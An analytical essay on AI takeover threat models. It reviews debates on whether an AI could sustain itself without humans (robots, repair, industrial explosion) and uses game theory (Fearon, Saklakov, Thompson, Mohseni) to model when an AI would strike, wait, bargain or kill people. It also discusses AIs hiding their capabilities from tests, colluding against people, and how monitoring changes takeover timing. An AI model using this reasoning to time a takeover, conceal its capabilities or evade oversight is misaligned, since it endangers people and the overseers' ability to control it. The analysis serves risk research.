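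They first disagreed about hands. Lee thinks robots are nowhere near matching the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Collier, who moderated, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record the touch data that robots would need to learn from. Cotra suspects that humanoids are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. People's experience with crude hands supports her. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Lee largely accepts that a good enough brain can do a lot with bad hands, saying that cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could do most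 tasks if somebody gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

His stronger objection is about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets hurt. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. Six years before the conversation, he had visited Starship, a company that makes simple delivery robots, little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They still hadn't, and he suspects that maintenance costs were part of the reason. Frequent breakdowns make a robot a bad investment in an economy with people, but a robot workforce on its own would shrink to nothing if it couldn't keep up with its repairs.

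Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said he would for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably, but not for repairs. He also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Both views look possible on current figures. Starting from 16,000 humanoids a year in 2025, production would reach 100 million a year in about six years if it doubled every six months, and in nearly 13 if it doubled annually. Denain and Rivière distrust the faster rate because it starts from a small base. They think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck.

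Cotra's forecast also rests on the possibility that AIs far more intelligent than people might invent something better than humanoids, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee replies that we have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but still can't build a bird. If robots need a body that heals, the technology might be decades away even for very clever AIs. Neither of them knows much about how quickly a superintelligence would invent things, which probably explains much of the gap between ten years and fifty.

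Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which AI still needs people but not their expertise. Cotra asked about a world in which people do only unskilled work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people. This milestone may matter more to the question of takeover than full self-sufficiency does. An AI that could direct unskilled workers through any job would no longer need experts, who are the hardest people to replace and perhaps the most likely to notice something wrong.

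Lee and Byrnes also have different amounts of industry in mind. Lee counts the people in mines, forests and crawl spaces who keep a modern economy going at its present size, while Byrnes imagines an AI that needs only a small supply of chips and can wait indefinitely for them. A chip industry that small might need far fewer workers than Lee thinks, but nobody in either conversation worked out how many.

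### What robots can do in 2026

Cotra wrote in January that AIs clearly lacked the abilities they would need to survive without people. Binder thought in August that progress in AI was already speeding up robotics. Engineers now train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and these robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

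Maintenance is still much harder. A robot that folds laundry or assembles boxes does a known job with materials that people have supplied, while a repair robot has to work out why a machine has stopped, take it apart and deal with whatever it finds inside. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If a repair has 20 steps and each one succeeds 96% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 44% of the time unless the robot can detect and correct its mistakes.

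General-purpose language models can also control robots. Binder reports that they run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. This supports Cotra's side of the argument about brains and bodies, because it suggests that some of what a model learns from text and images carries over to moving a body. It doesn't address Lee's main objection, because a short demonstration can test whether a model can control a robot's arm, but not how often the elbow wears out or whether another robot could replace it.

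### How fast robots could build more robots

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, their numbers could grow exponentially. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this growth into three stages.

1. AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build almost anything, and copy themselves much faster than large ones can.

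The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. To estimate how quickly robots could double it in the second stage, Forethought starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half that of its buildings and machines. At that rate, manufacturing could in theory replace them all in roughly two years. Running day and night under expert AI direction might cut this to one year. The appendix is more cautious and concludes with "a few years".

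Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and thinks that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. As evidence, it notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, call such comparisons weak evidence, because they prove that physical things can multiply quickly without showing that robots could. Forethought itself warns that one kind of slow-to-build equipment could hold back everything else.

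Binder reached a similar starting figure with better data. He used official US tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. From these he calculated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. With 2017 production methods, it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The first doubling would take longer because so few robots exist. Total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

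In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a very light solar power system that would last one year instead of the usual 25. In about ten days, it could generate enough energy to replace itself. If we include the factories and the time materials spend in transit, the system could double in ten days to a month. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might be harder to make that quickly, so the supply of chips might still limit an AI that had almost unlimited energy.

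Denain and Ho say this is the only public example they know of somebody working through the engineering with explicit assumptions about what AI can do. That makes it valuable, but it isn't a forecast. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

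These estimates also assume that people are still around at the start. Forethought's first stage consists of human labour, and Forethought expects people to speed up the second by helping to build robots and converting existing factories. Binder argues that it would hardly matter if machines couldn't do one task in 20, because people freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. If everyone were dead, nobody could do that task, and the economy could come to a halt.

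*The Emergence of Survivable Artificial Intelligence in the Physical World* (Yamakawa, 2023) is one of the few attempts to estimate how long an AI would need to become self-sufficient. It lists 21 technical challenges and suggests that the hardware ones could take more than 100 years without human help, and much less with it. But Yamakawa got the difficulty estimates by asking ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, and says to treat them as provisional. The 100-year figure is closer to a summary of what people had written by then than to an engineering estimate. The finding that human help would save a lot of time is more believable, because it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

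The number of robots at the start matters a great deal. The table assumes that an AI needs 100 million robots, the low end of Lee's range, and can double its stock every year. It combines these assumptions with the earlier formula for chips.

| Robots at the start | Years to reach 100 million | Chips left if *L* is 6 years | Chips left if *L* is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 1% | 28% |
| 16,000 | 13 | 12% | 53% |
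| 1 million | 7 | 33% | 72% |

Doubling every year is optimistic for robots working in ruins, since the estimate comes from an economy with all its suppliers intact. If each doubling took three years, an AI that began with 16,000 robots would need 38 years to reach 100 million. By then, if its chips lasted six years on average, only 0.2% of them would be left. But an AI that needs only a small chip industry could manage with far fewer robots.

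On this evidence, a large lead would not make an AI that resembles today's independent of people. It would lose the power grid within about a day, and existing robots couldn't maintain what was left. Byrnes's AI might manage without people, if anyone ever builds an AI that capable on so little hardware and it can find enough working robots. For other AIs, the surest way to shorten the rebuilding is to let people do much of it first. An AI that waited until companies had built a million robots would skip 19 of the 26 doublings that an AI starting with two would need.

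## When striking first beats waiting or bargaining

An AI that waits for companies to build its robots also gives people time to discover its goals and rival developers time to build a stronger AI. Whether waiting is better than striking first depends on how its chances of winning would change while it waited, how much it could keep after winning, and what it could get without fighting.

### What a strike is worth

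Count sole control of the world's resources as 1 and destruction as 0. Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of winning a conflict and a chance *q* of surviving afterwards without people. It could also have a settlement worth *s*. If fighting costs nothing, killing everyone is worth *pq* on average, so it beats settling only if

*pq* > *s*

If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, killing everyone is worth 0.09, so an AI that was 90% sure of victory would still do better to accept a fifth of the world. For anything like today's systems, the evidence on power grids and robots puts *q* close to zero, so even certain victory would not make striking the better choice.

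If a takeover keeps people at work, its value is not multiplied by *q*. It is worth *p*, or 0.9 in this example, minus the resources the AI uses to keep people alive and obedient. An AI that depends on human labour therefore has a strong reason not to kill people, but that dependence does little to deter it from ruling them.

An AI might still kill people if sparing them made victory less likely. In the table below, a strike that kills everyone has a 90% chance of success, compared with 50% for a takeover that spares them. Keeping people alive takes 5% of what the AI wins.

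| Option | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Take over and keep people working | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Settle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Killing becomes the best option only when *q* rises above about 0.53.

In these scores, a 50% chance of everything equals a guaranteed half. An AI that cares more about its first tenth of the world than its last would be more cautious. If the value it gets is the square root of its share, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45, so a takeover needs about a 45% chance of success to match it, instead of 20%.

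### Waiting for better odds

Suppose a takeover that spares people would succeed with probability 0.2 today and 0.9 in a year. Let *d* be the chance that people shut the AI down, or a rival overtakes it, before then. If the AI waits, its chance of success is 0.9(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.63, more than the 0.2 from striking at once. If *d* is 0.85, waiting is worth only 0.135, and the AI should strike. Waiting and striking are worth the same when *d* is about 0.78, so the AI has to be in serious danger before a poor chance now is worth more than a good chance later.

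Killing everyone early would make sense only if the AI were in even more danger, because *q* also rises as companies automate. If *q* goes from 0.1 to 0.8 over the year, killing everyone today is worth 0.02, while waiting is worth 0.108 even when *d* is 0.85, so striking early would be better only if *d* were above 0.97. Fear of a shutdown could easily lead an AI to seize power too soon, but it is a much weaker reason to kill everyone too soon.

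Safeguards can encourage an AI to strike early or to wait. Closer monitoring raises *d*, which gives an AI with something to hide a reason to strike sooner. But if the safeguards also cut its chance of succeeding today from 0.2 to 0.05, it should wait unless *d* is above 94%. The riskiest measures are those that threaten an AI without making an early attempt harder.

An AI in a hurry may also want a deal. With *d* at 0.85, it would prefer a reliable settlement worth 0.25 to either striking or waiting. People might accept such a settlement, since even a failed attack could do a lot of damage.

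### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Barnett also argues for peaceful coexistence on the grounds that fighting uses up resources and the AI might lose, so it would usually do better to compromise.

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about wars between countries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, when both sides could avoid a war's losses by agreeing in advance to its likely result. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 40%. If the war would destroy only a thousandth, far fewer splits would be better for both sides than fighting, but some still would be. So Barnett's argument isn't fully answered by the reply that an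 AI would lose almost nothing in a war on Earth compared with the resources of space.

Fearon found three reasons why rational parties might fight even so:

1. They have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.
2. They can't commit themselves to keeping a deal.
3. They can't divide what they are fighting over.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who proposed AI rights with Salib, applies this theory only to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. The theory would not be useful for a far stronger AI, because such an AI would lose so little by fighting.

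**Private information.** In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better information about both armies but couldn't use it to get a better offer. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work.

An AI that knew of a weakness in our defences would have the same difficulty, because we would fix the weakness as soon as the AI demonstrated it. Goldstein adds that nobody knows how to turn test scores into a chance of winning a war, and that no earlier war of this kind exists to learn from. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so rate their own chance of victory at 100%. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 56% of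 the resources by fighting, and no split can give both sides that much.

Testing might not reveal whether an AI is dangerous. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and can hide their ability easily enough, all of them do so, including well-meaning ones that want to continue their work. People then can't learn from tests how capable an AI is, and they can't treat concealment as proof of bad intentions. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

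**Commitment.** People have little reason to trust an AI's promise to share power if it will soon be strong enough to break it. Suppose people would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year, and that the war would again destroy a fifth of the resources. Suppose also that this year's resources are worth 1 and all later resources are worth 10. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 11 to people, or about 6.2. If they wait, the AI could let them have everything this year, but next year it would rather fight than leave them more than 36%, so they would get at most 4.6 in total. The AI could make peace more attractive only by promising them a larger share later, and nothing would force it to keep that promise.

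Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI ability would make this problem especially bad, because the weaker side would have little time to find allies or negotiate. Some compromises would also shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself make it stronger, so whichever side gives way is less able to enforce the rest of the deal.

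This is mainly a reason for people to attack early. An AI that is growing stronger has a reason to strike first only if it expects people to attack, and an AI that nobody suspects would do better to keep growing. But if people are getting better at detecting and retraining misaligned AIs, the AI has more reason to attack early, because its advantage would be temporary and people couldn't credibly promise never to use the new methods on it.

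**Indivisible stakes.** An off-switch is hard to divide, because either people can turn the AI off or they can't. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of the three reasons, since the side that gives way can usually accept something else in return, or the sides could take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that disputes of this kind are really commitment problems. For example, people and an AI could toss a coin for the off-switch, but the loser would have a strong reason to ignore the result.

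Barnett accepts that wars happen when one side misjudges its chances or refuses to compromise. His argument is good evidence that both sides would usually want a deal, but it doesn't show they could reach one and keep it. Courts solve much of this problem within a country, but they would help between people and an AI only while somebody could enforce their rulings against both sides.

A war that neither side wanted could also become far more destructive than either intended. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Countries at war have found limits that both sides recognise, such as rivers, borders and the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs might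 have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and many of their data centres could be inside human cities.

### Rival AIs as a deadline and as partners

Other AIs are the most likely reason for *d* to be high. Suppose five rivals each have a 20% chance of overtaking the AI within the year, and nothing else threatens it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, but waiting is still better, worth 0.29 compared with 0.2 for striking now. With seven rivals the chance rises to 79%, and striking is slightly better.

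Rivals could also remove the AI's reason to wait. Its chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.9 only if it outgrows everyone who might oppose it. If all the AIs improve at the same rate, its chance may be no better next year than it is now. But rivals that would help people resist an attack make an early strike less likely to succeed, so having many rivals is a reason to strike early only if the AI still has a reasonable chance of winning.

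It could instead ask some of those rivals to join it. Suppose three AIs acting together would have a 75% chance of taking over and would share the world equally. Each could then expect 0.25 of the world, more than the 0.2 it could expect alone. But any of them might warn people in return for a reward, and would gain if people could credibly offer it more than 0.25. An AI planning a joint takeover therefore has to trust the other AIs more than those AIs trust people.

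In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter expected AIs to cooperate against people even while competing with one another, noting that colonial powers fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples. Someone had earlier answered a similar suggestion by saying that AIs could trade with people too, and that it isn't clear why they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with us. The colonial comparison best counters the idea that rivalry alone protects the weak, since the colonial powers didn't need a common plan. It is weaker evidence about AIs that still depend on people or face people armed with AIs of their own.

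In another of Mohseni's models, AIs that keep more resources spread faster. This favors misaligned AIs, which keep the share that well-behaved AIs leave to people, so monitors are needed to stop them. Suppose that share is 10%, and a misaligned AI loses half its resources if caught. Monitors that catch 30% of offenders impose an average penalty of 15%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, the penalty falls as misaligned AIs spread. When more than a third of the AIs are misaligned, the rest can no longer stop them.

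### When a first strike would be dominant

Fearon illustrates the strongest case for attacking first with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. The repeated deals that Salib and Goldstein propose could fail for the same reason, since people could not punish an AI for a betrayal that left them powerless.

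No division of the world is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises the AI's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as shares of the world. Suppose the AI would win 60% of the time if it struck first but only 5% of the time if people did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the world by fighting. The AI would attack if it had less than 50% of the world, and people would attack if they had less than 85%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one side would always want to attack.

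Fearon doubted that any real war had started this way. European leaders in July 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but their countries had already lived in peace with the same weapons. Fearon thought such an advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. A first-strike advantage might matter more for an AI, because people could turn off the computers it runs on. Even in this example, an AI that nobody suspected would do better to wait if its chance of success was going to rise from 60% to 90%.

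In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) expects a capable and far-sighted AI without strong alignment or institutional safeguards to treat confrontation as "a dominant policy". In one example, the AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI and permanent freedom from shutdown is worth 99, so it should confront people if it loses less than about 49 units by doing so.

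The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that confrontation always succeeds, that waiting never makes the AI stronger, and that the AI doesn't need people to keep it running. If confrontation could fail and leave the AI with nothing, it would need a better than 51% chance of success to be the better choice, even if the attempt caused no other losses. With a *q* of 0.1, even certain victory would be worth only about 10 units.

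Whether the policy is best depends on what people do, so it isn't dominant in the strict sense, either. If people reduced the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, the largest loss the AI would accept to escape that risk would fall from 49 units to 8. If there were no risk at all, cooperating would be worth 100 units and confrontation at most 99, because taking control takes a step.

A first strike is strictly dominant only if it would leave the AI better off than being attacked, accepting the best settlement people would keep, or waiting while everyone left it alone. An AI that is growing stronger will usually do better by waiting if it is left alone. For an AI whose strength has already peaked, striking might be better than all three, but only if the AI could survive its own attack.

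An AI that was certain of winning and no longer needed people might also gain nothing by waiting. But nobody could threaten it, so it would not need to strike in self-defence. It could take control without killing anyone.

### What an AI sure of winning would gain by killing

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them for resources. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use, even though the sun has far more. It would leave them alone only if harvesting them took more energy than they yielded. Even then, the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power.

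Christiano replied that Soares should have estimated how much the AI would gain by not sparing humanity. He put it at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, mostly because keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. For humanity today, a trillionth of its resources would be about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see and respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

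Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI completely indifferent to people. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but thought it might replace us with a version it liked better. He also said he hadn't thought much about the question, because he cared mainly about what would happen to the rest of the universe.

Christiano's estimate makes it hard to justify near certainty that everyone would die, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy. An AI that always wanted more would give that up only if it valued human survival enough, and neither writer has much evidence about whether it would.

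Soares's other argument, that people might build a rival superintelligence, is weaker if the AI has complete control. One participant in the discussion noted that such an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a whole would gain almost nothing by ignoring human survival to save a few days, but one AI could gain a much larger share at the others' expense. Soares expected less conflict because he thought one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. So although having several closely matched AIs could protect people before a takeover, it could also endanger them afterward.

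Impatience could also make a month's delay seem like a large loss to an AI. But Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that such an AI would value a lengthy takeover less and be more willing to accept a deal from people.

His notes also estimate deaths from fighting separately from other deaths. If AIs take over and their industry doesn't wipe people out, he expects them to kill about a quarter of humanity on average to win or keep power, with only a 5% chance that they kill everyone. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. These are guesses, but they fit the model above. An AI struggling to win might kill many people but gain nothing by hunting down the survivors.

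### A superintelligence that lives off people

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even an AI with no concern for human welfare would usually leave people enough to live on. The AI in the model wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong for people to punish.

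| Case | What people can do | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Several equally strong AIs | Move production to a rival's territory | Takes part of their output, but not enough to make them leave |
| One AI that nobody can escape | Produce less after a large theft | Taxes them regularly |
| An AI with only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need to live | Pays in advance for more |

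In the first two cases, the AI restrains itself to protect its future income. Suppose it could steal 100 units this year, but only 10 a year after that because people would have less reason to produce. By taxing them, it could instead collect 40 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taxing is better when

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

so δ must be at least two thirds. In the last case, people refuse to make a surplus until the AI has paid for it. The AI agrees if it can wait for delivery and the goods are worth more to it than ignoring people.

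Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live indefinitely. That may be true once it is in control, but not while developers can still replace it. In Thompson's model, a patient AI protects people because it wants what they will produce, but in Saklakov's, AIs that care more about the future are more willing to attack because they don't want people to turn them off. A patient AI would have both reasons, so we can't tell from its patience alone which would be stronger.

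The model also assumes that people pose no threat, that their work remains worth having, and that the AI has no better use for the land they live on. Even then, Thompson accepts that the AI could enslave people, and expects it to give them food, healthcare and education only as far as this makes them more productive.

The result fails once human output is worth nothing. Suppose machines can produce everything the AI wants more cheaply, but people still own land and metal worth 100. Taxing their work would bring in nothing and seizing their property would bring in 100, so the AI would seize it however patient it is. People couldn't restrain the AI by threatening to stop work it no longer wants. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people's work valuable even if the AI could do it better, but that wouldn't by itself stop the AI from taking their land.

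Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though its industry might still harm people. They could then bribe it to do less damage. That could work if they had something it valued and couldn't take, but an AI this powerful could take almost anything they owned.

Mohseni reaches a more general version of this result. If an AI could produce 70% as much without people as with them, it would give up no more than 30% of its resources to keep their help. Competition between AIs for human partners could raise people's share up to that limit but no further. As the AI becomes fully independent, the limit falls to zero, whether or not economic growth has made people cheap to support. After that, trade can't leave people better off than they were before AI unless the AI cares about them. They might still keep what they had if they could seriously harm the AI, or if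 it wanted nothing they owned.

Mohseni therefore recommends making binding agreements while people can still halt development of more independent AI. Later agreements would reflect the AI's greater power, and even an early agreement would need a way to bind an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it.
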